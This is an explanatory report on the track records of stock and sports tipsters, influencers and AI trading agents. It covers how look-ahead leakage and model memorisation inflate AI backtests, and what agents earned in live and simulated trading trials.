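Brokers' analysts are partly comparable to tip sellers. They also publish recommendations, but they work for firms that can check their records. Kent Womack found in 1996 that shares rose a further 2.4% on average after American brokers' analysts began recommending them, and fell a further 9.1% over six months after a new "sell" rating. In 2001 Brad Barber and colleagues found that buying the highest-rated shares and betting against the lowest-rated ones earned over 4% a year more than benchmarks if investors updated their holdings daily. This required so much trading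 that the profit after costs was not reliably above zero.

Later estimates also put analysts ahead of people who post tips online. *Finfluencers* (Kakhbod, Kazempour and colleagues, 2024) cites work estimating that about 94% of professional analysts have some skill, compared with 56% of authors on Seeking Alpha, an investment site that applies editorial standards. The paper concludes that platforms that screen contributors carry better information, but also cites one study that found the reverse for Seeking Alpha. Better screening would fit Allen's explanation of why financial intermediaries exist.

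Copy-trading platforms let customers automatically copy another user's trades. This should weaken adverse selection, because the person being copied doesn't have to choose between trading and selling, and followers can see real trades instead of advertised ones. But the platform has to choose whom to show first, and ranking by recent returns favours people who took large risks and got lucky. In a 2020 experiment, Jose Apesteguia, Jörg Oechssler and Simon Weidenholzer found that showing people how well others had done led them to take more risk, and that adding a button to copy others increased risk-taking further.

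### Sports tipsters

Picks against the point spread are easy to judge because coin flips would get half of them right. *Sports Forecasting*, a research survey, describes a study of nearly 18,000 forecasts that 70 experts made about American professional football in the 2000 and 2001 seasons. Their picks against the spread were right 50% of the time, which loses about 4.5% of the money staked at odds of −110. They picked the winning team in 62% of games, while the market's favourite won 66%. These forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent ones would be, because they cover only about 500 games and the experts often made the same picks. In horse racing, a 1979 study found that professional handicappers picked the winner in 28.7% of races, while the favourite won 29.4%.

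Newspaper tipsters have some useful information, but not enough to make their tips profitable. Forrest and Simmons (2000) found that those covering English football ignored public information and did poorly against the betting odds. *Modelling the Behaviour and Performance of Australian Football Tipsters* repeats the analysis for five newspaper tipsters in Melbourne. Most passed simple tests of accuracy, but only two seemed to have useful information of their own. Brown and Reade (2018) report in *The Wisdom of Amateur Crowds* that Spann and Skiera (2009) found betting odds picked the right winner 53.7% of the time alone and 56.5% when combined with professional tips. Betting on the combined forecast still lost 9.1%, because the bookmaker's margin was larger than the improvement.

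The one profitable result comes from people who gave their tips away. Brown and Reade collected 1.79 million tips by 4,995 randomly chosen users of Oddsportal, a site that compares odds and ranks its tipsters but pays no prizes. From 2012 to 2017, betting on every outcome in the sample lost 2.3%. Betting only on the majority's pick in matches with at least two tipsters gained 1.3% over 68,339 bets. This gain is about three and a half standard errors above zero, so it is unlikely to be luck. But a follower would have to wait for the last tip to know the majority's pick, and the odds might have moved by then.

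Brown and Reade then tried to identify the good tipsters. Following the majority view among tipsters with better past returns gained 1.1%, and following the majority view among more experienced tipsters gained 0.8%. Neither result was significantly different from following everyone. The information came from averaging many people's opinions, so a customer who bought one person's picks, even a highly ranked tipster's, would have missed most of it.

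There is much less research on subscription picks, and sellers are reluctant to help. A Front Office Sports reporter approached more than 15 betting influencers for *Sports Betting Influencers Are Unstoppable. Can Gamblers Trust Them?*, and only one agreed to an interview. He charges $20 a month. Many of the others had automated replies, some offering ten picks for $100.

Walter Picks' *Our Prop Picks Lost Money This Year…* is a rare published report of a loss. It covers a service's bets on player statistics, chosen by people or a model. In 2025 the service won 126 bets and lost 125, and was down 11.51 units, or 4.6% of the total staked if each bet was one unit. Someone choosing bets by coin flip would expect almost the same result, but a bettor with a long-run win rate of 55% would do that badly about one year in 14.

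Walter Picks also says that this was its first losing year in seven. If each earlier season had about as many bets at similar odds, someone betting by coin flip would profit in all six only about once in 8,000 attempts. The record is self-reported, and only services with good histories are likely to publish one, but it is consistent with an edge that has since shrunk. A skilled bettor might also reasonably sell picks on player statistics, since bookmakers tend to accept only small stakes on those bets.

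### Betting slips on social media

Many popular tipsters are "affiliates", who give their picks away and earn commission from bookmakers for the customers they bring in. *Assessing the bets advertised on Twitter by gambling operators and gambling affiliates* (Houghton and Moss, 2022) covers every bet that five affiliates and five bookmakers advertised over two weeks in September 2019. A bettor who staked the same amount on every bet would have lost 12.5% on the affiliates' bets and 20.5% on the bookmakers'. The affiliates followed up on about one in five of their winning bets and fewer than one in fifty of their losing ones.

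Makinde, Onasanya and Adelakun (2026), in *The Statistical Profitability of Social Media Sports Betting Influencers*, avoided this selective reporting by downloading the full message histories of three Nigerian tipsters with 4.7 million followers between them. They checked 5,467 slips from July 2023 to August 2025, all posted before the matches, against the bookmaker's records. The tipsters lost 25% of the $4.8 million staked. A follower who put the same amount on each slip would have lost 38%, and none of the four bet-sizing methods tested made a profit. Slips that offered less than ten times the stake lost about 10%, and those that offered more than a hundred times lost 74%.

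These losses are much larger than a bookmaker's usual margin, but they don't show that the tipsters chose badly. Most long-odds slips are accumulators, single bets on several results that pay only if all of them happen, and the margin compounds with each result added. The bookmaker in the study returns 93.2% of stakes on average, so randomly chosen bets lose this much:

| Results combined in one slip | Average loss |
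|---|---|
| 1 | 6.8% |
| 4 | 24.5% |
| 7 | 38.9% |
| 10 | 50.5% |
| 19 | 73.7% |

A follower who bought random seven-match accumulators would have lost about as much as the tipsters' followers did. This comparison is rough because Makinde and colleagues don't report how many results each slip combined, and their figures on odds conflict: they give median odds of 265, yet classify only about a quarter of slips as paying more than a hundred times the stake. Still, it gives no reason to think the tipsters picked worse than chance.

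Some people suspect affiliates of losing on purpose, because bookmakers often pay them a share of what their followers lose. One tipster quoted in the BBC's *The social media tipsters who win when you lose* says he has seen others encourage followers to keep reinvesting their winnings, then deliberately give them a losing tip for the last bet. To do this reliably, a tipster would need to know which bets are worse than their odds suggest. Recommending accumulators is much easier because it requires no such knowledge. In The Irish Times' *How online tipsters make a profit when punters lose*, an employee of a large tipping company says that accumulators nearly always lose but are the most popular tips because they promise the biggest winnings. The company made €70,000 to €90,000 a month from customers' losses.

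### Share tips that do worse than chance

Kakhbod and colleagues studied 72 million posts on StockTwits, a social network for investors, from July 2013 to January 2017. For each of 29,475 people, they measured how the shares they praised or criticized did over the next 20 trading days, after removing the part explained by the market and four common styles of stock. Using a statistical model to separate skill from luck, they estimated that 29% of posters were skilled, 17% had no skill and 55% were "antiskilled", meaning that following their advice would do worse than the benchmark. The average poster's advice lost 0.6% a month on this measure, before trading costs.

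The model's 55% counts everyone whose true result is below zero, including many who are barely worse than unskilled. The most common result in this group is a loss of about 0.3% a month. The standard error for the typical poster is 2.9% a month, so the data give a much better estimate for posters as a whole than for any one of them. Fewer than 3% of posters were unambiguously skilled. The study also covers people who post opinions, and half of those with a known follower count had ten followers or fewer, so that half had little opportunity to sell a signal instead of trading on it.

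People with more followers in February 2018, after the posts in the study, were less likely to be skilled. A tenfold increase in posts also went with a 3.3-percentage-point lower probability of skill. Swiss Finance Institute's *Finfluencers under the Microscope* attributes popularity mostly to frequent, entertaining posts, even when the posts were too optimistic and came near a price peak.

Video influencers seem to do even worse. UNSW BusinessThink's *What is the hidden cost of investment advice on social media?* reports a 2026 talk by Dominik Papies, who worked with Jan Jacobsen to study about 46,000 videos from 231 YouTube channels. They simulated a viewer who bought each recommendation the day after the video and held it for a year, or until the channel said to sell. The median portfolio finished 43 percentage points behind the S&P 500. Part of that gap probably arose because the channels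 favoured volatile shares and cryptocurrencies, and purchases made in late 2021 would have been followed by the 2022 crash. Subscriber numbers did not predict results, but the study left out channels with fewer than 10,000 subscribers, so it could not compare popular influencers with obscure ones.

Chasing recent gains is one explanation for these losses. Papies and Jacobsen found that recommended shares had typically beaten the market before the video and lagged it afterwards. But the habit explains little on StockTwits, where someone whose posts all chased the past week's biggest moves was only about three percentage points more likely to be antiskilled than someone who never did. Jaffe and Mahoney found that newsletters also tended to recommend recent winners but did not trail their benchmarks.

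The choice of shares may matter more. An investor has to borrow a share to bet against it, and when borrowing is difficult or expensive, pessimists stay out and optimists set the price. If shares widely discussed online are often overpriced for this reason, people who praise them will tend to trail the benchmark, however carefully they choose among them. Kakhbod and colleagues find some support for this, as posters who praised shares that were hard to bet against were more likely to be antiskilled, and those who criticized them were more likely to be skilled. A fairer test of negative skill would compare each recommendation with a random pick from the shares people were discussing that day.

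Followers' taste for confidence explains why bad advisers keep their audience, but it doesn't explain why their advice is bad. It can also make followers bet more. *Comparing football bettors response to social media marketing* (Houghton and Moss, 2020) reports an experiment in which bettors were more confident in moderately complex bets, and more likely to place them, when the bets appeared on an affiliate's account. A large audience can also cause losses if followers push up the price of a thinly traded share and buy near the top. But a poster with ten followers cannot move a price alone, so this can explain ordinary posters' losses only if many of them crowd into the same shares.

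If advice is reliably worse than chance, trading against it should make money. The 2023 version of *Finfluencers* reported that doing so gained 1.2% a month, but the abstracts of later versions leave this claim out. Since most of the bad advice is too optimistic, trading against it mainly means short selling popular shares, and the cost of borrowing them could absorb much of the gain.

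## Why backtests of AI trading show profits that later vanish

The seller of a new AI stock picker can produce ten years of results within days by running a backtest, a trial of a strategy on past data. Backtests overstate the profits of AI systems more than those of most strategies because of look-ahead leakage, which occurs when information from after the decision date reaches the trial through the data or the model's memory. A system trading live has no information from the future, so the profit that leakage created disappears. Buyers can't see leakage in a chart of past returns, and a careful seller's backtest will tend to look worse than a careless rival's because it contains less leakage.

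### News that arrives too early

Companies often report earnings a few minutes after the US stock market closes at 4 p.m. If a backtest matches news to prices by date alone, a headline from 4:05 p.m. gets paired with that day's closing price. The simulated trader then buys at a price set before the news came out.

Wang measured the effect of this error using rta-bench-1, a November 2026 benchmark that replays the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 decline and most of 2026. Wang tested a simple rule that bought a share for one day after a headline reported that the company had beaten estimates or raised its outlook, and bet against the share after a miss or a cut. On the 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% a trade when headlines were matched to prices by date. It lost 0.067% a trade when Wang released each headline at its publication time and traded at the next market open. With $10,000 in every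 trade, a profit of about $14,200 became a loss of about $3,100. The difference came mainly from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on those headlines seemed to earn 1.03% each when matched by date, but lost 0.083% at prices a trader could have got.

Economic statistics create the same problem. The US inflation figure for March comes out in April, so a backtest that dates it to March gives the trader weeks of foresight. Guan and Chen (2026) avoid this in *Leakage-Aware Benchmarking of LLM Forecasting* by giving their model only information available at the end of each month. In place of inflation figures not yet released, they use the daily estimates that the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland had published by then.

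Seeing the news early helps a trader only if they can also trade at the price from before the news. Wang let two models read the evening's headlines before deciding but made them buy and sell at the next open, as in the other runs. The opening price already reflected the news, so their trades beat the market by 0.02% over five days, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Wang's check for leaks replaces every price and headline after a chosen day with random ones, then replays the model's recorded replies. If anything the model saw up to that day changes, future data has leaked. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 recorded runs. The original version checked three fixed days in each period and missed three of the four kinds in 2026, because the agents made no decisions on those days. After Wang moved the checks to decision days, they caught all 48 planted leaks. A seller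 could therefore check a backtest in good faith and still advertise profits that came from a leak.

### What the model remembers

Even when a backtest's data are correctly timestamped, a model trained on web articles about how shares moved and why can "forecast" 2022 by recalling it. Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relation. For periods after the model's training data ends, the correlation was 0.25, which is not reliably different from zero. The model also got the direction right for 75% of the 2022 moves, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction.

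This memory did not make the model a better trader. Adding companies' names to the market data did not improve the 20-day forecasts Wang asked it for. Across the benchmark, agents that saw real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more than agents that saw disguised ones, but mainly because they had more exposure to the market.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. It tested five published trading agents on GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023, over two half-years in which the market rose by almost the same amount, 13.8% in 2021 and 13.4% in 2024. In the second period, which came after the cutoff, all five agents' returns were 50% to 72% lower and their Sharpe ratios 51% to 62% lower. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Sury) describes a similar result from a university finance class, where a group of students built a strategy that "predicted"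 Nvidia's 2023 rise almost perfectly but failed when tested on data from after the model's cutoff.

Li, Zeng and colleagues also changed the agents' inputs, for example by removing earnings reports or replacing prices with random ones. The agents kept 69% to 82% of their predictions, which the researchers take as a sign that the agents were reciting from memory. This is weaker evidence than the fall in returns, because an agent that answers "buy" 80% of the time, whatever its inputs, would repeat its answer 68% of the time by chance.

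*Look-Ahead-Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) also compares AI models with strategies that have no memory. Several models used the same software to trade the same five large technology shares, again in two half-years when simply holding the shares earned similar returns (25.3% and 24.8%). The table shows how many percentage points some of the strategies finished above or below the return from holding the shares.

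| Strategy | April to September 2021 | July to December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +13.8 | −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +19.3 | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | +20.7 | −1.0 |
| Pitinf-Large | +6.0 | +7.3 |
| Buying recent winners | +8.0 | +5.8 |
| Random trading | −13.9 | −24.2 |

The Llama models and DeepSeek lost 15 to 22 points of their advantage. Pitinf-Large, a commercial model designed to contain no information from after January 2020, lost none. But random trading, which doesn't rely on memory, also did 10 points worse in the second period. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a fall in returns after the cutoff can't by itself show that a model was using its memory, because the market has changed too. Memory probably inflated the 2021 results, since all three ordinary models fell by more than random trading did, but five shares and two half-years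 are too few to tell by how much.

### Exposure and chance

Even a backtest without leaks can make an agent look skilled. Wang ran six models a total of 91 times and split each run's return into alpha and exposure to the market, company size, growth shares and recent winners. No run had a statistically significant alpha, and exposure accounted for 78% of the return in the median run.

A single run is a weak test. Its alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so an agent would need to beat the return predicted by its exposures by roughly 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck. The average alpha over all the runs, a stronger test, was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which leaves little room for skill in choosing shares.

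In 2022, a fund tracking the S&P 500 lost 18.6%, while all six models did better on average and two made small gains. A seller could advertise this as skill at protecting money in a falling market, but the agents had kept more than half their money out of shares. Their timing was poor in 2020, when they had 69% of their money in shares at the peak in February, 14% at the bottom in March and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. A rule that follows price trends without forecasting anything gained 67.4% in 2020 and 19.0% in 2026, more than any of the agents.

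Reading the news did not help the agents either. All five models that traded more than a few times tended to buy companies with good news, but the news score they relied on had almost no relation to the next week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two of the models, returns fell by 0.3 points on average, well within chance. When Wang gave each company another company's headlines, returns fell by 2.2 points, also within chance. But Wang tested only 56 of the largest US companies, and Lopez-Lira and Tang had found that prices drift most after news about small ones.

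A ranking of AI traders based on one run per model would largely reflect chance. The best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart, compared with an average gap of 5.2 points between runs that differed only in the seed. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the return by 5.4 points on average, though the code had also changed slightly between runs.

### Twenty years instead of six months

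Many published agents have made a profit in tests on a few famous shares over a few months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026) first repeated a test of FinMem, an agent that stores and retrieves past news. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. In the repeat, over the same dates, FinMem gained 19.9% with GPT-4o-mini and 5.3% with the larger GPT-4o. Tesla's shares fell by about 20% over those months, so FinMem still did well, but the size of its gain depended heavily on the setup.

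They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, with FINSABER, a backtesting system that covers 2004 to 2024. Testing today's famous shares over past years is a form of look-ahead, because nobody knew then which companies would become famous. FINSABER avoids this by choosing from the S&P 500 as it stood at the time, including companies that later left the stock exchange. It picks a new set of shares at regular intervals, and each selection method covered 63 to 91 companies over the two decades.

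With randomly chosen shares, buying and holding earned 6.7% a year, FinAgent earned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. When the system chose shares that had recently risen, FinAgent earned 14.0% a year, against 9.9% for holding them. But its Sharpe ratio was 0.10, against 0.38 for holding, and its alpha of 6.6% could easily have been luck. Both agents were too cautious in years when the market rose strongly and took too much risk when it fell sharply.

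Li, Kim and colleagues did not remove the models' memory of the test years, so any leakage should have helped the agents. That makes the agents' poor results more convincing, but also hard to reconcile with the large effect of memory in *Profit Mirage*. The difference may arise because models remember heavily covered companies much better than ordinary ones, which is also why Sury expects large companies' backtests to be less reliable. When Li, Kim and colleagues ran the agents for the whole period on the four famous shares from the earlier test, the agents clearly led only on Tesla.

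### Leaks that pass statistical tests

Gencay gave a strategy the next day's returns, and it passed the deflated Sharpe ratio test because its results were far too good to be luck. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the years used for choosing strategies. A final test on years kept aside did not expose the leak either, because the data for those years contained it too, and the ratio rose to 51.5.

A Sharpe ratio of 35 should make anyone suspicious, but smaller leaks are more dangerous because they produce believable numbers, as the 32-basis-point news rule did. Gencay's remedy lets the model build strategies only from a fixed list of inputs that excludes future data. This blocks leaks through the inputs, but the model can still choose a strategy because its training data showed that it worked.

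Xu and colleagues looked for safeguards of this kind in 18 studies of AI trading from 2022 to 2026. They assessed each study on six points, leaving out any that did not apply. Of the 16 studies where the model's memory mattered, 11 did not address whether the model could have learned about the test period in training. None fully documented the timing of its information, how it chose its shares, its trading costs or how it selected its final settings. Eight of the ten studies that used real prices and gave complete dates had no continuous test as long as a year. According to the review's text, four studies reported results for more than one kind of market, but its table of judgments shows six.

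Some studies used future information without giving the trading system future prices. FinMem chose its risk setting by looking at which one earned most in the test period. FinCon, a system of several cooperating agents, traded only shares with more than 800 news articles over a period that included the test, a count nobody could have known in advance. CryptoTrade justified its choice of cryptocurrencies with market values from June 2024, although some of its tests covered 2023.

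Leaving out costs can also create an apparent profit. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of another system, TradingAgents, whose Sharpe ratio fell from 0.43 to 0.22 once the researchers included costs. The review doesn't show that any particular profit was false, because Xu and colleagues judged what the studies reported and did not rerun them. They also picked the studies by hand, so the counts may not be typical of the field.

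### Hiding names and testing after the cutoff

One response to the memory problem is to hide from the model which companies and years it is trading. Wang's benchmark replaces company names with codes and dates with day numbers, sets all starting prices to 100, and masks well-known people and products in the headlines. A model may still recognize the period, because a market that loses a third of its value in 23 trading days looks like early 2020 even with the dates hidden.

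Hiding company names also changes the task, so the gap between the two versions does not measure memory alone. In Wang's test, agents that saw disguised companies held less of the market. Benhenda cites a 2023 study by Glasserman and Lin in which removing company names could improve trading signals, because the names had distracted the model.

Testing only after the training cutoff is more convincing, but outsiders usually can't verify the cutoff the vendor states. The agent's search tools or stored notes can also bring in later information even when the model itself has none. The test period is also short. GPT-5.6 Luna's training data ended in February 2026 and Wang's data stops on 11 November, which leaves about nine months of trading after the cutoff. Proving skill usually takes many years, and the test has to start over with each new model.

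Models trained only on text from before a chosen date can be tested over longer periods, if the dates on the training text are reliable. Pitinf-Large's steady results suggest that this can work, but its lead of 6 to 7 points over holding the same five shares is not much larger than the typical gap between two of Wang's runs with different seeds.

Researchers can also give the model a narrower task. Sury recommends asking it to score the language of a company's earnings call, for example how evasive the finance chief sounds, and then testing separately whether the scores predict returns. The model is less likely to recall the share price if the prompt doesn't ask about it, though Sury notes that its training data may include later articles about whether the company's statements proved true.

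Li, Zeng and colleagues have the model write a trading rule instead of choosing each trade, and favour rules whose decisions change when the inputs do. In the year from July 2024, after GPT-4o's cutoff, their system gained 165% on Tesla and 171% on Bitcoin, while holding them returned 58% and 70%. Those gains can't come from GPT-4o's memory of that year, but the test covers one year and six well-known assets, five of which rose. The paper's Sharpe ratios also aren't adjusted for the number of rules the system tried. In the same test, three older multi-agent systems beat buying and holding on all six assets. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that almost every published agent fails to beat a random baseline after the cutoff.

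### Stronger models

These tests cover models that were mid-sized or already outdated by late 2026. Wang used GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Llama 3.2 3B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, none of them among the strongest available. The agents in *Profit Mirage* ran on GPT-4o, as did some of FINSABER's tests, and Benhenda's ordinary models were older open-weight ones.

Better models have not clearly produced better trading results so far. Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average return of Wang's six models in 2026 and 2020, but Wang ran it only once per period with names hidden, and none of its alphas was significant. Gencay repeated the search for strategies with the newer Claude Sonnet 5, and the best of its 80 valid proposals lost 29% in the years set aside, while GPT-4.1's best had gained 4.7%. Benhenda argues that larger ordinary models do worse after the cutoff because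 they rely more on what they remember, but the evidence is weak, since the larger Llama model beat the smaller one in both periods.

Stronger models seem to have memorized more. On the 2022 recall test, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.06, Haiku 4.5 scored 0.24, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.69. A more capable system might still find an edge that Wang's agents missed, since they answered a single prompt for each decision, with no tools, no long-term memory and no information beyond public prices and news. But a backtest on years covered by the model's training data would be poor evidence of an edge, because memorization could produce the same profit. Trading at live prices would be a more convincing test.

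## What AI agents have earned at real market prices

Researchers have tested AI agents by having them trade at live prices, which rules out leakage, and most of the agents have lost money. Some trials used real money, and others used paper trading, which is trading with simulated money. Paper trading is an easier test because simulated orders usually go through even when nobody in the market would have taken the other side.

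### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six AI models $10,000 of real money each to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices, its own positions and its recent results. It could search the web, keep notes and place orders, and no human overruled its trades. All six chose from the same 29 series of contracts, on subjects from temperatures to share indices, and could put at most 15% of an account into one market. From 9 February they also traded with real money on Polymarket, where they could look for contracts themselves.

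| Model | Kalshi trades | Kalshi return | Polymarket trades | Polymarket return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 361 | −16.0% | 95 | −0.1% |
| Grok 4.20 (early version) | 424 | −20.0% | 18 | −1.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 452 | −20.5% | 127 | −0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 886 | −25.9% | 86 | −2.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 664 | −30.5% | 155 | −1.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 129 | −30.8% | 0 | 0.0% |

The average loss was 23.9% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The models may have chosen better markets on Polymarket, but they also made far fewer trades there, 481 compared with 2,916, so much of the money may have stayed in cash. Zhang and colleagues compare the Polymarket result with an average Kalshi loss of 22.6% over the same four weeks. The 22.6% figure is hard to reconcile with their table, in which the Kalshi accounts lost about ten percentage points between 14 February and 9 March.

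Trading costs probably explain a large part of the Kalshi losses. The gap between buying and selling prices on prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents, so a model that buys at 50 cents may be able to sell at only 48. If Kalshi's 2025 fee formula applied to both trades, the model would lose 5.5 cents on an outlay of 51.75 cents, or 10.6%, without any move in market prices. An agent that did this twice with its whole account would lose about a fifth of its money. The prompts encouraged such trading by presenting short-term price moves as one of two ways to profit. Depending on the model, only 19% to 32% of the positions closed early made money.

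In March, Zhang and colleagues added four newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but tested them in only three days of paper trading. On Polymarket, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% and Opus 4.6 lost 10.1%. Three days are too few to distinguish either result from luck.

Losses were larger in Alpha Arena, an earlier contest in which the lab Nof1 gave six models $10,000 of real money each to trade cryptocurrencies for just over two weeks. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the balances when the contest ended on 3 November 2025. Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek had $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 had between $4,126 and $5,799. Together the six lost 29.5% of their money. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* puts GPT-5's loss at 63%, while ForkLog's figure implies 59%.

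### Thousands of agents on one platform

A contest between six accounts cannot show what happens when thousands of customers use the same agent. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on two platforms that their own laboratory built. On the first, DX Terminal Pro, 3,505 users deposited real money, in the cryptocurrency ether, into accounts called vaults. Each vault had an agent that traded for 21 days from 26 February 2026, and every agent ran the same model, Qwen3-235B. The agents could trade 12 memecoins, which are cryptocurrencies people buy mostly for fun or speculation.

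The median vault ended with 49.2% of its stake, and only 16.2% of vaults made a profit. The platform charged 2.3% on every token swap, so a vault that swapped its whole balance 30 times would have lost half of it in fees. But fees cannot explain the whole result. Trading of about $20 million implies roughly $460,000 in total fees, and users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited. The vaults as a group therefore lost much less than the median vault, which suggests that a few vaults made large gains or that the bigger ones did better. The contest also eliminated the weakest token from time to time, which probably hurt anyone still holding it.

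The vaults crowded into the same trades. On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active vaults bought one token within an hour, at a peak rate of 441 purchases a minute. The agents shared a model, a prompt design and a short list of tokens, so they reached the same decision at nearly the same time. Vaults that bought late in that hour probably paid more because hundreds of earlier purchases had already raised the price. This is a severe case of dilution, since customers' nearly identical agents were competing for the same trade.

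On the laboratory's second platform, users created their own agents to trade perpetuals, contracts that track the price of an asset and allow trading with borrowed money. Between 500 and 599 agents traded there from June to August 2026, mostly with $10,000 of simulated money each, though a small group of users traded real money. Over four days in August, the agents made a profit on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange. Over a week, 15% of the agents and 53% of the human accounts made money. The human sample came from a leaderboard, so these traders may be better than most retail traders.

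The simulated accounts also had easier terms than real ones, because orders never moved the price and borrowing was free. Even so, the agents had lost a combined $217,000 by late July. About two-thirds of that, $148,000, came from the trades themselves, and the rest came from fees.

The platform's design determined much of what the agents bought. It showed them a list of the three biggest risers, the three biggest fallers and the three most traded contracts. These nine contracts accounted for 46.5% of new positions, compared with the 8.9% expected from random choice. Agents chose the third-biggest riser about 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was not on the list. Customers may therefore think they are getting their own agent's judgement when much of the choice comes from a list shown to every customer's agent.

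A stronger model would not necessarily have helped. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the platform with several leading models and found no significant difference in the quality of their decisions. A bigger problem was that the agents borrowed about as heavily in volatile markets as in calm ones. The median trade lost 0.11% in the calmest markets and 0.98% in the most volatile. Forced closures, which happen when losses use up the money backing a position, ended 3% of positions but accounted for 74% of gross losses.

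### Shares, currencies and options

Jiang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models*, gave each of several agents $10,000 of simulated money to trade US shares for seven weeks from 19 November 2025. DeepSeek-V3 gained 14.2%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 0.7% and GPT-5 lost 1.0%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 4.3%. They argue that the weaker models repeated consensus views that prices already reflected. This is plausible, but seven weeks is too short to establish it, especially since two runs of the same model in Wang's stock benchmark could easily end five points apart.

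DeepSeek models made money in both this contest and Alpha Arena. Together the two results are slightly better evidence than either alone, but nobody has shown that the two agents used the same approach. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* reports on six weeks of live currency trading in 2026, in which taking more risk did not necessarily bring better results. GPT-5.4 kept its positions small, which limited both its gains and its losses.

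Trading costs can erase small gains. *LiveOption* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, in simulated options trading on replayed 2025 prices. Three models had slightly positive average returns on options that expire on the day of purchase, the best of them 0.14%. These returns assumed a trading cost of a hundredth of a cent per contract. All three gains disappeared when Luo and colleagues raised the cost to half a cent, based on the actual gap between buying and selling prices.

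### Betting on a football season

In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues replayed the 2023–24 English Premier League season with simulated money. It is closer to a backtest than a live trial, but it used real odds, with an overround of 5.3%. Five AI models each bet through the season five times. They received decades of match data, wrote their own forecasting programs and had to place at least one bet every matchday. For comparison, Grady and colleagues tested Dixon-Coles, a well-known statistical model from 1997, and gave two people a week each to build a model for the same task. One had two years' experience of modelling football, and the other was an AI researcher new to betting.

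| Bettor | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Football modeller | +5.1% | one run | one run | 39 |
| AI researcher | −4.3% | one run | one run | 140 |
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 115 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 202 |
| Dixon-Coles | −15.4% | one run | one run | 249 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 221 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 360 |
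| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 178 |

Three of the 25 AI runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The losses came mainly from poor forecasting, since every model's probabilities were less accurate than the market's on the bets it placed. Careless betting made the losses worse. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for sizing its bets but never used it, and accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

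The human results are encouraging but not conclusive. The football modeller made only 39 bets and, by the modeller's own probabilities, had a 38% chance of losing money on them. Each person also had only one attempt, while GPT-5.4's best and worst runs were 67 points apart. The modeller's method, which may be more informative than the result, was to design about 260 inputs, keep fewer than ten after strict testing, and rarely bet. When Grady and colleagues showed Opus 4.6 the experts' marking scheme for a good betting strategy, its average loss over three runs fell to 0.7%.

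The models had some advantages that a live bettor would lack, including training data that extended past the end of the season. GPT-5.4 wrote in its reasoning that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but, as the instructions required, it followed its statistical model instead. Running GPT-5.4 for one season cost about $2,000, so someone betting $10,000 would need a 20% gain to pay for the agent.

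### How an accurate forecaster loses money

KellyBench's models lost money because their forecasts were worse than the market's, but a forecaster can also be more accurate than the market and still lose money. Gu and colleagues note that on Prophet Arena, a leaderboard that turns AI forecasts into trades, every agent loses money even though several have better accuracy scores than the market. Fees and price gaps are part of the reason, and so is how much the agents stake on each forecast.

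Suppose a forecaster looks at six contracts that each cost 50 cents. The forecast for one is 70%, which is exactly right, and the forecast for each of the other five is 55%, when the true chance is 45%. By the Brier score, the forecaster is slightly more accurate than the market overall, because the one large correction outweighs the five small errors. But someone who buys one of each contract can expect to gain 20 cents on the first and lose 5 cents on each of the others, for an expected total loss of 5 cents. If they instead split the six contracts in proportion to the gap between forecast and price, they buy 2.67 of the first and 0.67 of each of the others, for an expected total gain of about 37 cents.

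This is the betting rule that Gu and colleagues recommend for forecasters who do well on the Brier score:

contracts to buy = k × (forecast − price)

Here k sets the overall size of the bets, and a negative result means buying No. Other accuracy scores have their own matching rules. The rule for the logarithmic score uses the difference between the logarithms of the forecast and the price.

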